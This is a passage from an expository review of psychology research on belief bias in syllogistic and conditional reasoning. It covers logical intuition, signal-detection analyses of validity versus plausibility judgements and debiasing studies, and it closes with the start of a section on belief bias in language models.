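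The valid conclusion also sounds more like the premises, because it repeats the word "no". This is the atmosphere effect that Evans and colleagues had to control for in 1983. The conditional arguments had a similar pattern. In one, the premises are that if a child is crying, the child is sad, and that a child is crying. The valid conclusion (the child is sad) matches the conditional premise, while the invalid one (the child is happy) reverses part of it. In the liking and brightness experiments, every valid argument had a matching conclusion and no invalid argument did.

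Meyer-Grant and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments, with plans recorded before data collection. They reproduced the liking effect for conditionals and syllogisms with the original kind of materials, but it disappeared when they controlled for the surface features. They also found signs that people deliberately used those features to choose their ratings, as one might when asked something as odd as how likeable a sentence is. Purcell and colleagues mention two earlier findings, that the liking effect is stronger in people with higher cognitive ability and that it changes when working memory is under load. These also suggest deliberation, because an effortless process should not depend on either.

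Disjunctions remain an exception because their surface features cannot be separated from their validity. If the premises are that the sky is either blue or green and that it is not green, a valid conclusion has to be affirmative. Meyer-Grant and colleagues therefore left disjunctions out. These arguments had produced the largest difference in liking, and no experiment of this design can show whether validity or wording was responsible.

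Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Always look on the bright side of logic?*, offered a different explanation for the brightness ratings. In their view, people look for a difference in brightness and use validity as a substitute only if they can't find one. When the researchers made the difference between the shades easy to see, validity no longer affected the ratings.

The word "brightness" was also confusing. In the original experiments, the darker grey text counted as brighter because it stood out more against the white background. When Hayes and colleagues asked for ratings of "darkness" instead, the effect of validity again disappeared. People who were better at telling the shades apart were less influenced by validity, whereas an automatic feeling of fluency should have affected people whether or not they could see the difference. The researchers could also sort participants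 into those who relied on the shade, those who relied on validity and those who guessed.

These criticisms apply to ratings of liking and brightness, and people might still have logical intuitions in the task of judging belief or validity on cue. Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, tested this in three experiments with 113, 137 and 254 participants. Alongside ordinary arguments, they used what they called pseudovalid ones, which look strong but are invalid. An argument of this kind would be:

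- If a child is crying, then it is sad.
- A child is sad.
- Therefore, the child is crying.

The child might be sad without crying, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The premises also don't establish that the child is not crying, but that conclusion looks much weaker. If people were sensitive to validity, seeing one of these invalid conclusions rather than the other should not affect their belief judgements. But in all three experiments, pseudovalidity interfered with judgements of belief as much as real validity did. The third experiment used more complex forms of argument, including *modus tollens*.

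Ghasemi and colleagues accept that people draw these inferences intuitively and that the inferences affect their judgements. They deny that the intuitions are logical, because they think people respond to superficial features of an argument that often accompany validity. One of the colleagues, Handley, had also worked on the 2011 experiment and the liking studies. In their 2023 commentary *Illusory intuitions*, Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek argue that a person who reaches the correct answer this way is right and wrong at the same time. A shortcut that gives the logical answer on the problems in an experiment may not do so on others.

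An argument's meaning may matter as well as its wording. Mekik, Vivier and Markovits, in *A "logical intuition" based on semantic associations* (2025), start from the evidence that people feel some discomfort when they call a believable but invalid argument valid. They point out that people respond differently to arguments of the same form, depending on what knowledge comes to mind. Suppose an argument says that if a stone hits a window, the window breaks, and that the window is broken, so a stone hit it. Many readers will quickly think of a football or a burglar and doubt the conclusion. That doubt could make them uneasy even if they had no sense of the argument's logical form. With a less familiar subject, they might think of no alternative and feel no unease.

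Defenders of logical intuition can reply that a fast process need not be perfect to count as logical, and that it should work only for simple arguments. In *Inference complexity and the logic bias effect in conditional reasoning*, Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of logical intuition in two experiments. They varied the complexity of conditional arguments by using *modus ponens* or *modus tollens* and by changing the wording of the conclusion. Validity interfered with judgements of belief more than belief interfered with judgements of validity on some arguments but not others, depending on their complexity. Ricco and colleagues conclude that intuitive logic has limits even among everyday inferences.

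This fits a proposal that only simple and familiar patterns become automatic. It also fits the idea that people rely on a surface cue, because a negation or a change of wording makes the cue harder to read. The study also complicates the link with ability, because people who were more disposed to think analytically showed more interference from validity, but people with more working memory capacity showed less. Thompson and colleagues' results for people with high cognitive capacity seem to show the opposite, perhaps because the two groups of researchers measured different abilities.

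In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that the believability of the conclusion affected how well people told valid from invalid arguments when the syllogisms were complex, but not when they were simple. This would be expected if people can judge a simple argument before belief has much chance to interfere, although it does not show what they base that judgment on.

People often respond to an argument's structure before they make an effort to reason, and this can interfere with their judgement of whether its conclusion is believable, even though that judgement doesn't depend on logic. The older theory is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, if it implies that people respond only to content until they make that effort. But no experiment has shown that they are responding to validity rather than to a cue that usually accompanies it.

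The difference matters in practice for belief bias. On easy valid arguments such as the one about whales, a surface cue and validity lead to the same answer, so the cue could help a reader resist an unbelievable conclusion. The roses argument, which has much the same structure as the one about the sad child, looks valid, so a reader who relied on either the cue or belief would be more inclined to accept it. To find the mistake, the reader would have to check whether the premises leave another possibility open.

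## Whether people can judge validity and plausibility separately

A person who accepts the roses argument may be judging whether the premises support the conclusion rather than whether the conclusion must be true given the premises. If flowers and roses both have petals, it is fairly plausible that roses are flowers, so "yes" is a sensible answer to the first question and a mistake only for the second. If people do not distinguish the two questions, much of belief bias could be a misunderstanding of the task, because it is reasonable to use background knowledge when judging plausibility.

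Psychologists test whether people can judge validity and plausibility separately by giving the same arguments to two groups. They ask one group, the necessity group, whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They ask the other, the plausibility group, whether the premises make the conclusion plausible. They call judgements of necessity deductive and judgements of plausibility inductive.

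### Rips's reversal

Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, introduced this method to test whether people judge all arguments on a single scale of strength. If they do, the two questions differ only in how strong an argument must be to pass, with a higher threshold for "necessary" than for "plausible". The question would then shift the threshold, just as the believability of a conclusion does in the shifted-threshold explanation of belief bias.

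His arguments varied in validity and in whether they fitted what people know about causes. One of his examples can be extended to show all four combinations:

| | Fits causal knowledge | Conflicts with causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty, so Jill rolls in the mud. | Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, so Jill rolls in the mud. |
| Invalid | Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty. | Jill rolls in the mud, so Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean. |

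Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, report that most people in both the plausibility group and the necessity group accepted the valid arguments and rejected the invalid ones that conflicted with causal knowledge. The plausibility group also generally accepted invalid arguments that fitted causal knowledge, such as that a car hits a wall and therefore slows down, but the necessity group did not. The necessity group called about 20 per cent of all the invalid arguments valid.

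Rips also found that which argument people accepted more often depended on the question. The necessity group accepted the valid argument, in which Jill gets clean, more often than the invalid one, in which she gets dirty, and the plausibility group did the opposite. Rips and Asmuth, in *Mathematical Induction and Induction in Mathematics*, take such reversals as a sign that people use different methods for the two questions. If people judged both on a single scale of strength and changed only the threshold for acceptance, they should accept the stronger argument at least as often as the weaker one, whichever question they were asked.

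The plausibility group's answers are also odd because, given the premises, a conclusion that must be true is as plausible as it could be. Anyone who accepts that Jill rolled in the mud and got clean has to accept that she rolled in the mud, whichever question they are answering. People who rejected this argument were probably reacting to the strange premise instead of supposing it to be true.

It is uncertain how much we can conclude from the reversal. According to Lassiter and Goodman, the necessity group was only slightly more likely than the plausibility group to accept valid arguments that conflicted with causal knowledge. They found nothing similar in their own experiment or in later work by Heit and Rotello.

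Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, also suggest a way to keep the single scale. People judging plausibility may add a premise, such as that rolling in the mud tends to make people dirty. The groups would then be using the same scale to judge different arguments. But the question would then affect what information people take into account, as well as how strong they require an argument to be.

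### Removing the background knowledge

To prevent people from adding premises, Heit and Rotello replaced the content with letters. One valid argument was that Jill does D and Jill does R, so Jill does D. One invalid argument was that Robert does not do V, so Robert does S. They gave eight arguments to 80 students, half in each group, who accepted these percentages:

| | Necessity group | Plausibility group |
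|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89 | 93 |
| Invalid | 22 | 55 |

The students clearly paid attention to which question they were asked, because it made a large difference to their answers on invalid arguments. It is less clear what the plausibility group thought they were judging. The fact that Robert does not do V is no reason to think he does S, so students who called that argument strong may have meant only that the conclusion was possible.

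Discriminability (d′) averaged 1.68 in the necessity group and 0.93 in the plausibility group, whereas a change in threshold alone would have left it the same. The distribution for valid arguments was wider than the one for invalid arguments, which can make d′ look lower at a lenient threshold, but Heit and Rotello reached similar conclusions with a measure that allows for this. When they plotted ROC curves from confidence ratings, the two groups' points also fell on different curves.

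Dube, Rotello and Heit later used this test on belief bias and got the opposite result, since the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on one curve. By the same standard, changing the question affects how well people separate valid from invalid arguments, while changing the believability of the conclusion mainly affects how willing they are to say "valid".

### Typicality, similarity and the number of premises

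In a second experiment, Heit and Rotello gave 96 people arguments about categories such as birds, mammals and fruit, with properties labeled only by letters. Some arguments named a typical member of the category, such as robins, and others named an unusual one, such as penguins. The percentages of arguments accepted are below, with an example of each kind.

| | Necessity group | Plausibility group |
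|---|---|---|
| All birds have property C, so all robins do | 94 | 90 |
| All birds have property D, so all penguins do | 89 | 85 |
| All robins have property E, so all birds do | 25 | 60 |
| All penguins have property F, so all birds do | 24 | 53 |

d′ was again higher in the necessity group, at 1.69 compared with 0.78. But content also had some influence on judgements of necessity. Whatever is true of all birds is true of penguins just as surely as of robins, yet both groups accepted the valid arguments about unusual members 5 points less often. The effect of typicality was small but statistically significant across the whole experiment, and did not differ reliably between the groups. Some people may have doubted that penguins are birds, which the argument leaves unstated, though that is also a matter of content.

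Rotello and Heit continued this work in 2009 with arguments of different lengths. Learning that cows and mice have a certain kind of bone makes it more plausible that horses have it. More examples can add support, but no number of them makes the conclusion necessary. For arguments with three premises, the necessity group accepted 94 per cent of the valid ones and 6 per cent of the invalid ones, while the plausibility group accepted 95 and 17 per cent. The average d′ was 3.31 for necessity and 2.56 for plausibility.

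In 2010 Heit and Rotello varied how similar the animals in the premises were to those in the conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) reviews the whole series of experiments. Similarity, typicality and the number of premises had more effect on judgements of plausibility, while validity had more effect on judgements of necessity. When people had to judge necessity quickly, they became less sensitive to validity and more sensitive to similarity, so their answers looked more like judgements of plausibility.

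Heit and Rotello explained these results with a two-dimensional model, in which each argument has one value for logical correctness and another for how well it fits with associative knowledge, such as that cows resemble horses. In the model, people use both values for both questions, but they rely mostly on correctness when judging necessity and give more weight to associations when judging plausibility. In simulations, this model reproduced the differences in d′ and the effects of similarity and length, but a model with one dimension and two thresholds did not.

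The two-dimensional model gives a simple explanation of why belief can affect judgements of validity even when people understand the question. They give less weight to what they know about the subject, but they still give it some. But Hayes and colleagues caution that it is too early to treat the case for two processes as settled.

### How one scale can produce different values of d′

Lassiter and Goodman argue that the differences in d′ come from the meanings of words such as "necessary" and "plausible". In their model, people have only one measure of an argument's strength, which is the probability of the conclusion given the premises. Each word then transforms that probability:

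probability of "it is *M* that *C*" = (probability of *C* given the premises)^α

Here *C* is the conclusion, *M* is a word such as "plausible", and α is a number specific to that word, which is higher for more demanding words. The full model also allows for some random answers.

Lassiter and Goodman estimated α at 1.38 for "necessary" and 0.24 for "plausible", relative to a conclusion with no such word. If the plain conclusion has a probability of 0.5, the model raises it to the power α, which gives 0.38 for "necessary" and 0.85 for "plausible", ignoring random answers. If the conclusion is certain, the probability is 1 for both words, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The words therefore make a large difference to middling arguments and none to the strongest, which is roughly what Heit and Rotello found.

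To test the model, the researchers put the word "necessary" or "plausible" into each conclusion, as in "it is plausible that horses have enzyme X". They analysed answers from 485 people, who said whether they agreed with each conclusion, assuming the premises were true. With "necessary", people accepted 82 per cent of the valid arguments and 41 per cent of the invalid ones. With "plausible", they accepted 94 and 82 per cent. d′, a measure of how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, was 1.15 for "necessary" and 0.63 for "plausible", so changing one word reproduced the difference that others had attributed to separate kinds of reasoning.

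The model accounted for between 32 and 60 per cent of the variation in acceptance rates, depending on the word, and Lassiter and Goodman found that much of the rest was noise. The model also implies that the arguments should have the same order of strength whichever word is used. The average rank correlation between words was 0.53, where 1 would mean identical orders. This is well above chance, and noise would lower the correlation even if the true orders were identical, but some of the differences may be real.

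The experiment is better evidence about everyday uses of "necessary" than about deliberate judgements of validity. Participants rejected nearly a fifth of the valid arguments and accepted two-fifths of the invalid ones as necessary. Heit and Rotello had given their necessity group a definition of validity, which may lead people to judge more rigorously than they would by just interpreting the word.

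### What would rule out a single scale

The dispute is partly about how much a single-scale theory has to predict. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, argue that researchers should assume only that a stronger argument never has a lower acceptance rate than a weaker one, not that acceptance rates rise evenly with strength. Researchers can then use state-trace analysis to check whether two tasks put the conditions of an experiment in the same order.

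These invented percentages show the difference. The last two columns are alternative results for the plausibility group:

| | Necessity group | Plausibility group, same order | Plausibility group, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, strange premise | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| Invalid, likely conclusion | 30 | 75 | 85 |
| Invalid, unlikely conclusion | 10 | 30 | 20 |

In the "same order" column, the gap between the valid argument and the likely conclusion is 15 points, compared with 50 in the necessity group, and the d′ for the two arguments is 0.61 instead of 1.37. This drop in d′ would rule out a single scale with equal bell curves, but not a single scale on which strength and acceptance are related in some other way. In the "different order" column, the likely conclusion ranks above the valid argument. If that reversal is too large to be due to chance, no change in a common threshold can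 explain it.

Rips reported that the order of the results differed between the two groups. Heit and Rotello's results for birds and other categories follow the same order in both groups (94, 89, 25 and 24 per cent for necessity; 90, 85, 60 and 53 per cent for plausibility), so they do not rule out a single scale by this stricter test.

Even a reversal in the order of the arguments is decisive evidence of two scales only if each group uses the same threshold for every argument. Research on belief bias gives reason to doubt this, since people seem to set a lower threshold for believable conclusions. If they lower it more when judging plausibility than when judging necessity, the order could reverse even if they judge strength on a single scale.

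Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested a large set of signal detection models on data from a 2011 study by Singmann and Klauer, a database of earlier experiments and their own new experiment. They rejected almost all the testable models, including every two-dimensional one. The only model that fitted all three data sources had a single dimension of argument strength, with independent thresholds for judging validity and plausibility. A change that makes people more willing to say "valid" therefore need not make them equally willing to say "plausible".

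An extra dimension usually makes a model more flexible, but the treatment of thresholds also affects which patterns a model allows. A one-dimensional model can therefore succeed where a two-dimensional one failed. A model flexible enough to fit every pattern is not testable, because no data can reject it.

Stephens and colleagues report in their supplementary results that, for one family of arguments in the new experiment, the effect of validity on acceptance depended on which question people were asked (p = .017). Researchers have often treated such an interaction as evidence of two processes, but the one-dimensional model could account for it. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018) likewise concluded from three experiments in *The dimensionality of reasoning* that a single process can explain both kinds of judgement.

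In their 2019 paper, Stephens and colleagues extend the criticism to the wider evidence for dual-process theory. They reanalysed data from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited in support of the theory, including Evans and Curtis-Holmes's study of time pressure and De Neys's study of memory load. They found no significant evidence of more than one underlying variable in either study, or in the 2001 experiments in which Evans, Handley and Harper asked some people whether conclusions were necessary and others whether they were possible.

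Most of the papers did not report how much people's answers varied, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about the variation. Six of the sixteen tests gave evidence of more than one variable when the researchers assumed very little variation, and none did when they assumed more. These results weaken the case for two processes but do not show that there is only one. A test may find no reversal because it has too little data, or because two processes affect acceptance in ways that preserve the order.

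### Strict instructions and prior belief

In *The influence of cognitive ability and instructional set on causal conditional inference*, Evans, Handley and colleagues (2010) looked more directly at whether instructions reduce the effect of belief. They measured people's general intelligence and asked them to draw inferences from causal statements, some more believable than others. For example, the premises might be that if petrol becomes more expensive, people drive less, and that petrol has become more expensive. A reader who doubts the first premise may be reluctant to conclude that people drive less, although the conclusion follows.

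One group received strict instructions to reason deductively, and another received pragmatic instructions, which were closer to everyday reasoning. Prior belief influenced people of higher ability significantly less than people of lower ability under the strict instructions, but not under the pragmatic ones. Higher ability therefore seems to have helped people set their beliefs aside when the task required it, but it did not make them less responsive to their beliefs in general.

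This study concerned beliefs about a premise, whereas most studies of belief bias vary the believability of the conclusion. The instructions are therefore especially important, because people who doubt a premise have good reason not to accept what follows from it, unless they have been asked to suppose it is true. Statistical modelling also suggested that people's answers changed because of something that tended to accompany disbelief in the premise, rather than the disbelief itself. One possibility is how easily people think of exceptions, such as commuters who have to drive whatever petrol costs.

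Evans and colleagues considered the results consistent with dual-process theories. Stephens and colleagues reanalysed them in 2019, comparing people of high and low ability across the different instructions, beliefs and kinds of inference, and found that a single underlying variable was enough to fit the data (p = .529). The instructions can therefore affect how people reason even if they do not engage a separate process.

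How far people can follow the instruction to judge validity matters more for belief bias than the number of processes. They can follow it to a considerable extent, since they reject as invalid many arguments that others accept as plausible. Confusing validity with plausibility may explain some belief bias, but clear instructions do not remove the bias. Belief still had a large effect in the third of the 1983 experiments, which used the strictest instructions.

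## What reduces belief bias, and by how much

Clear instructions leave much of the bias in place, so researchers have also tried changing the order in which people read an argument, teaching them logic, and explaining a typical mistake before testing them. Several of these interventions clearly change people's answers, but it is often less clear whether they reduce the influence of belief or just make people more cautious.

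### Less bias or more caution

Researchers usually judge that an intervention has worked when more people reject invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as the one about roses. But anyone who becomes more reluctant to say "valid" will reject more of these arguments, even if belief influences them as much as before.

Take the person in the earlier example with a d′ of 1, who uses a lenient threshold for believable conclusions and a strict one for unbelievable conclusions. Suppose a warning to be careful raises both thresholds by half a standard deviation. Signal detection theory predicts these acceptance rates, in per cent:

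| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 90 | 79 |
| Invalid, believable | 62 | 42 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 58 | 38 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 21 | 10 |

After the warning, the person correctly rejects 58 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, up from 38 per cent, but also wrongly rejects more valid arguments, so overall accuracy stays at 66 per cent. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, believability raises acceptance by 36.5 percentage points both before and after the warning. A study that used only invalid arguments with believable conclusions would report a large improvement.

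A study can rule this out by including valid and invalid arguments, each with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. It can also have people pick the valid one of two syllogisms, as Trippas, Verde and Handley did in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*.

### Explaining the task more fully

In the last of their five experiments in 1992, Newstead and colleagues gave people very long instructions that explained how logic works and what validity and necessity mean. Belief bias fell. The same four researchers tried to repeat the result in 1994, in *Debiasing by instruction*, with less success. Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, compare the percentages of correct answers in the two studies with those in the first of the 1983 experiments:

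| | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable |
|---|---|---|
| 1983, first experiment | 92 | 8 |
| 1992, long instructions | 75 | 83 |
| 1994, same instructions | 81 | 56 |

The rise from 8 to 83 per cent exaggerates the effect of the instructions. In 1992, a control group without the instructions already rejected 50 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so Macchi and colleagues suspect that the sample was unusually good at the task. They also point out that the instructions told people to reject a conclusion unless they were "absolutely sure" that it followed. This may have made people reject more conclusions of every kind, and people did accept fewer valid conclusions than usual.

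By a rough calculation, caution alone could explain most of the increase in correct rejections of the invalid arguments, from 50 to 83 per cent. Suppose the control group accepted 92 per cent of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, as people did in 1983. If they had become just cautious enough to accept only 75 per cent, without reasoning any better, their correct rejections of the invalid arguments would have risen to about 77 per cent.

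In the first of the 1994 study's three experiments, instructions that emphasised logical necessity did not remove the bias. The second experiment repeated the long instructions exactly and included problems with neutral conclusions, because the 1992 experiment had included them and they might have made a difference. Belief still had a significant effect. In the third experiment, elaborate instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity significantly reduced the effect of belief. The researchers concluded that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

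The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Belief still had a significant effect in 1994, but 56 per cent correct is well above the 29 per cent in the pooled 1983 figures. The same instructions may have helped in both studies and looked more effective in 1992 because the sample was stronger. Instructions that didn't explain necessity worked in the third experiment, so it is also doubtful that this explanation is the main thing people need.

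Macchi and colleagues think that such instructions fail because they are confusing. In 1983, for example, researchers told people to judge whether a conclusion followed logically and also to assume that the information in the passage was true. People without training in logic could take this to mean that truth matters to the answer. But researchers can't easily drop the instruction to assume the information is true, because it keeps people's doubts about the premises from affecting their answers.

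Their alternative was to change a single question. They gave Italian humanities students the argument that all flowers fade and all roses fade, so all roses are flowers. Some students had taken a 64-hour course in logic, and they answered at the end of their logic exam. The percentages who correctly rejected the argument were:

| Question | No logic course | Logic course |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion follows | 4 | 10 |
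| Whether it can be inferred by the criteria of logic | 41 | 67 |
| Whether it necessarily follows | 66 | 77 |

Nine in ten students who had just finished a logic exam accepted an invalid argument when asked only whether the conclusion followed. Most students with the same training rejected it when the question was more precise, so the first group could probably have seen the flaw. Macchi and colleagues conclude that people often don't realise what kind of judgement the experimenter wants.

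But the 162 students who answered the two more precise questions saw only this one invalid argument, and the word "necessarily" may have made them more inclined to say "no" to any argument. In Lassiter and Goodman's experiment, described earlier, people accepted fewer arguments, both valid and invalid, when the conclusion contained "necessary" instead of "plausible". The researchers also had not assigned students to the questions at random, because the 130 who answered the plain question came from an earlier experiment.

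The wording cannot be the whole explanation of belief bias either, because the 1983 instructions already specified that the conclusion had to follow necessarily.

### Putting the premises or the conclusion first

By the late 1990s, Evans and his colleagues had come to think that stressing logic in the instructions did little to weaken belief bias. But among the students who thought aloud in 1983, those who began with the premises were less influenced by belief than those who began with the conclusion. If the starting point caused the difference, an experimenter could reduce the bias by controlling what people read first.

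Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, tested this with 80 students and the 1983 problems. Half of the students saw the premises above the conclusion, which is the usual order, and half saw the conclusion at the top. Each student judged eight syllogisms, two of each kind, and they accepted these percentages:

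| | Premises first | Conclusion first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89 | 59 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 69 | 50 |
| Invalid, believable | 78 | 63 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 35 | 23 |

Believable conclusions were accepted more often than unbelievable ones, by 31 points when the premises came first and by 25 points when the conclusion came first. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and it was opposite to the prediction that the effect would be larger when the conclusion came first.

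The order did affect how well people reasoned. Validity raised acceptance by 23 percentage points when the premises came first, but by only 11 when the conclusion came first, and the 11-point effect was not statistically significant. Students who saw the conclusion first also accepted fewer arguments overall (48 per cent compared with 68) and took longer to answer. Because the experiment included all four kinds of argument, it shows that putting the conclusion first made people both more reluctant to say "valid" and worse at telling which arguments were valid.

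Lambell and colleagues suggest that people naturally reason from premises to conclusion, and that starting with the conclusion makes it harder to build a mental model of the premises. They also suggest that putting the conclusion first didn't increase belief bias because the bias might already have been too strong for a change of order to make it worse. Putting extra emphasis on the premises didn't clearly reduce the bias either. Belief affected acceptance rates by 29 points among students who saw the premises alone for three seconds before the conclusion appeared, compared with 34 points among those who saw the whole problem at once with the premises first. With only 20 students in each group, this difference is weak evidence that the extra emphasis helped.

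So the 1983 pattern may instead have arisen because people who were already reasoning carefully chose to start with the premises. If so, telling a careless reader to start there wouldn't make them reason carefully.

Another way to reduce belief bias may be to hide the conclusion and ask people to produce their own. Morley, Evans and Handley found no belief bias when people did this, but Lambell and colleagues cite 1980s work by Oakhill and Johnson-Laird in which belief did influence the conclusions people produced. The method is also of limited use for assessing somebody else's argument, because the reader usually knows the conclusion already.

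### Training in logic

Instructions explain what the question means, whereas training also teaches people how to answer it. In 2009, Prowse Turner and Thompson taught people about logical necessity and showed them that the same premises can be represented in more than one way. They used verbal explanations and Venn diagrams, which show how categories overlap. The training addresses the mistake in the roses argument, where a reader imagines one arrangement that fits the premises and doesn't look for another.

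The training made people more accurate at judging syllogisms and at estimating how well they had done overall, but it helped them less with recognising which problems they were likely to get wrong. That limits its usefulness for readers who check an argument only when they feel unsure about it.

In 2020, Stephens and colleagues added practice with immediate feedback and had participants judge conditional arguments before and after a lesson. According to Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, participants accepted more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones after the lesson. If the lesson had only made them more cautious, they would have accepted fewer of both, so it must have made them better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

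Ghasemi and colleagues adapted this lesson for two experiments. The students read slides that used diagrams to explain why some forms are valid and others are not, then judged 12 practice arguments and learned after each one whether they were right. Before and after the lesson, they judged 32 arguments, half for validity and half for believability. No topic appeared in both sets, so the students could not rely on remembering their earlier answers.

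In the first experiment, 202 students learned about *modus ponens*, *modus tollens* and two tempting fallacies, affirming the consequent (as in the earlier argument about the sad child) and denying the antecedent (if a child is crying, it is sad; the child is not crying; so it is not sad). Even after the explanation, they did poorly on the practice arguments, with 90 per cent correct on *modus ponens* but only 54 and 52 per cent on the fallacies, close to guessing.

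The second experiment, with 130 students, covered only *modus ponens* and affirming the consequent. Students who scored below 90 per cent in practice had to repeat the lesson, up to three attempts, and 98 of them eventually reached that score.

To measure the effect on judgements of validity, the researchers compared each form with a version that had the opposite conclusion. For affirming the consequent, for example, the comparison argument concluded that the sad child was not crying. Neither conclusion follows, so an ideal reasoner would reject both and the gap in acceptance would be zero. For a valid form, the gap would be 100 percentage points. The estimated gaps were:

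| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, valid forms | 81 | 78 |
| Experiment 1, fallacies | 81 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, valid forms | 97 | 99 |
| Experiment 2, fallacies | 93 | 21 |

Before the lesson, students treated the fallacies much like valid arguments. Afterwards they rejected many more of them, especially in the second experiment, without becoming noticeably worse at judging valid forms.

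However, better logic did not reliably weaken the influence of belief. In the first experiment, believability affected judgements of validity less after the lesson. The researchers' estimates imply that the odds of calling an argument valid were about seven times as high for believable conclusions as for unbelievable ones before the lesson, and a little under four times as high afterwards. In the second experiment, the lesson worked much better, but the researchers found no credible change in the effect of belief. So people can learn to spot a particular fallacy and still be more willing to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable.

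The training improved students' judgements of validity but had little effect on their judgements of believability. They still found the conclusions of the tempting fallacies more believable than the opposite conclusions, even after learning that neither followed from the premises.

The students took the final test in the same 50-minute session as the lesson, so the experiments don't show how long the improvement lasts. They applied what they had learned to new subjects, but the first experiment showed little sign that the lesson helped with argument forms it had left out.

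### Explaining the mistake briefly

Much shorter training has produced large and lasting improvements on other reasoning problems. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Participants in the training group read an explanation of the solution.

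The researchers used the two-response method, in which people give a hurried first answer and then reconsider it, to test whether the training improves first answers or makes people more likely to correct wrong ones. The training improved first answers, and people who solved the problem mostly did so with their first answer.

In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) extended the method to two other kinds of problem. In one kind, people had to weigh a stereotype against the sizes of two groups, as in the problem about accountants and clowns. The other tested the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. After training, most participants gave the right answer from the start. In the paper's follow-up studies, the improvement lasted at least two months.

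More recent studies have tested the same approach with repeated sessions and in another language. In *Boosting debiasing*, a second session within a week helped almost everyone in the sample, and the effects were still there two months later. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar immediate benefit among 147 French speakers on the bat-and-ball, stereotype and conjunction problems.

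None of these tasks involves judging whether an argument is valid. Boissin, Caparos and De Neys (2023) tried the approach on that task, and their title, *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?*, suggests that it was less successful there. A plausible reason is that a single rule, such as "choose the larger group", can solve every stereotype problem of the kind used in training, but no comparably simple rule works for all syllogisms, because validity depends on the form. A rule such as "be suspicious of believable conclusions" would help with the roses argument but would also lead people to reject valid arguments.

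Evidence about debiasing in general doesn't show how well debiasing works for belief bias. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of training for students, with 10,941 participants. The trials covered many kinds of cognitive bias, and an average across them could hide large differences in how well training works for the bat-and-ball problem and for syllogisms.

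### Longer and less formal arguments

Researchers have rarely tested ways of reducing belief bias on the arguments people meet in essays, speeches or newspapers. The premises and conclusion of a syllogism are clearly marked, but in a longer argument readers first have to work out what the author is claiming and which statements are meant to support it.

Two experiments in *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009) came somewhat closer to everyday reading by having participants judge the strength of everyday arguments whose conclusions agreed with their beliefs, went against them or were neutral. The training taught the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. A trained reader could object, for example, that two satisfied customers are poor evidence that a product is good.

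Belief bias disappeared when trained participants wrote down why an argument was strong or weak, but their beliefs still influenced them when they rated its strength on a scale. The researchers concluded that training helps only if the task makes people think consciously about the evidence. In the second experiment, instructions meant to encourage people to reason without relying on context did not reduce the bias.

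Asking for written reasons is therefore promising, but a person might write a sound criticism of an argument and still keep the same impression of it. The training was also in statistics, so it doesn't show whether people would get better at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow.

When a study uses ratings, its result can also depend on the statistical method, as Deans-Browne and Singmann found with political arguments. Training could therefore appear to work or fail depending on which method the researchers used.

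Short lessons in logic may do little to reduce belief bias when people judge political arguments in conversational language. In the second study by Gampa and colleagues, participants judged such arguments just after brief training in logic, yet they did little better than guessing and their politics still affected their answers. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. Even these arguments were only a few sentences long, so participants did not have to find the premises in pages of prose, a skill that courses in argument mapping try to teach.

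## Belief bias in language models

People can now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check whether an argument is valid. These models learn by predicting text written mostly by people, so they could pick up people's reasoning errors along with their knowledge. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta and colleagues found early evidence of belief bias in language models. Researchers in this field usually call the bias a content effect.

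### Fourteen models on 160 syllogisms

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models from eight organisations for belief bias. They made three more versions of each of 40 syllogisms by switching the order of the premises, replacing the subject matter with invented words such as "blargs", or doing both. They labelled each syllogism for whether its conclusion followed and whether it was believable. The two labels agreed on 82 of the 160 syllogisms and conflicted on 78. In one conflicting example, the conclusion is believable but doesn't follow: all things with an engine need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines.

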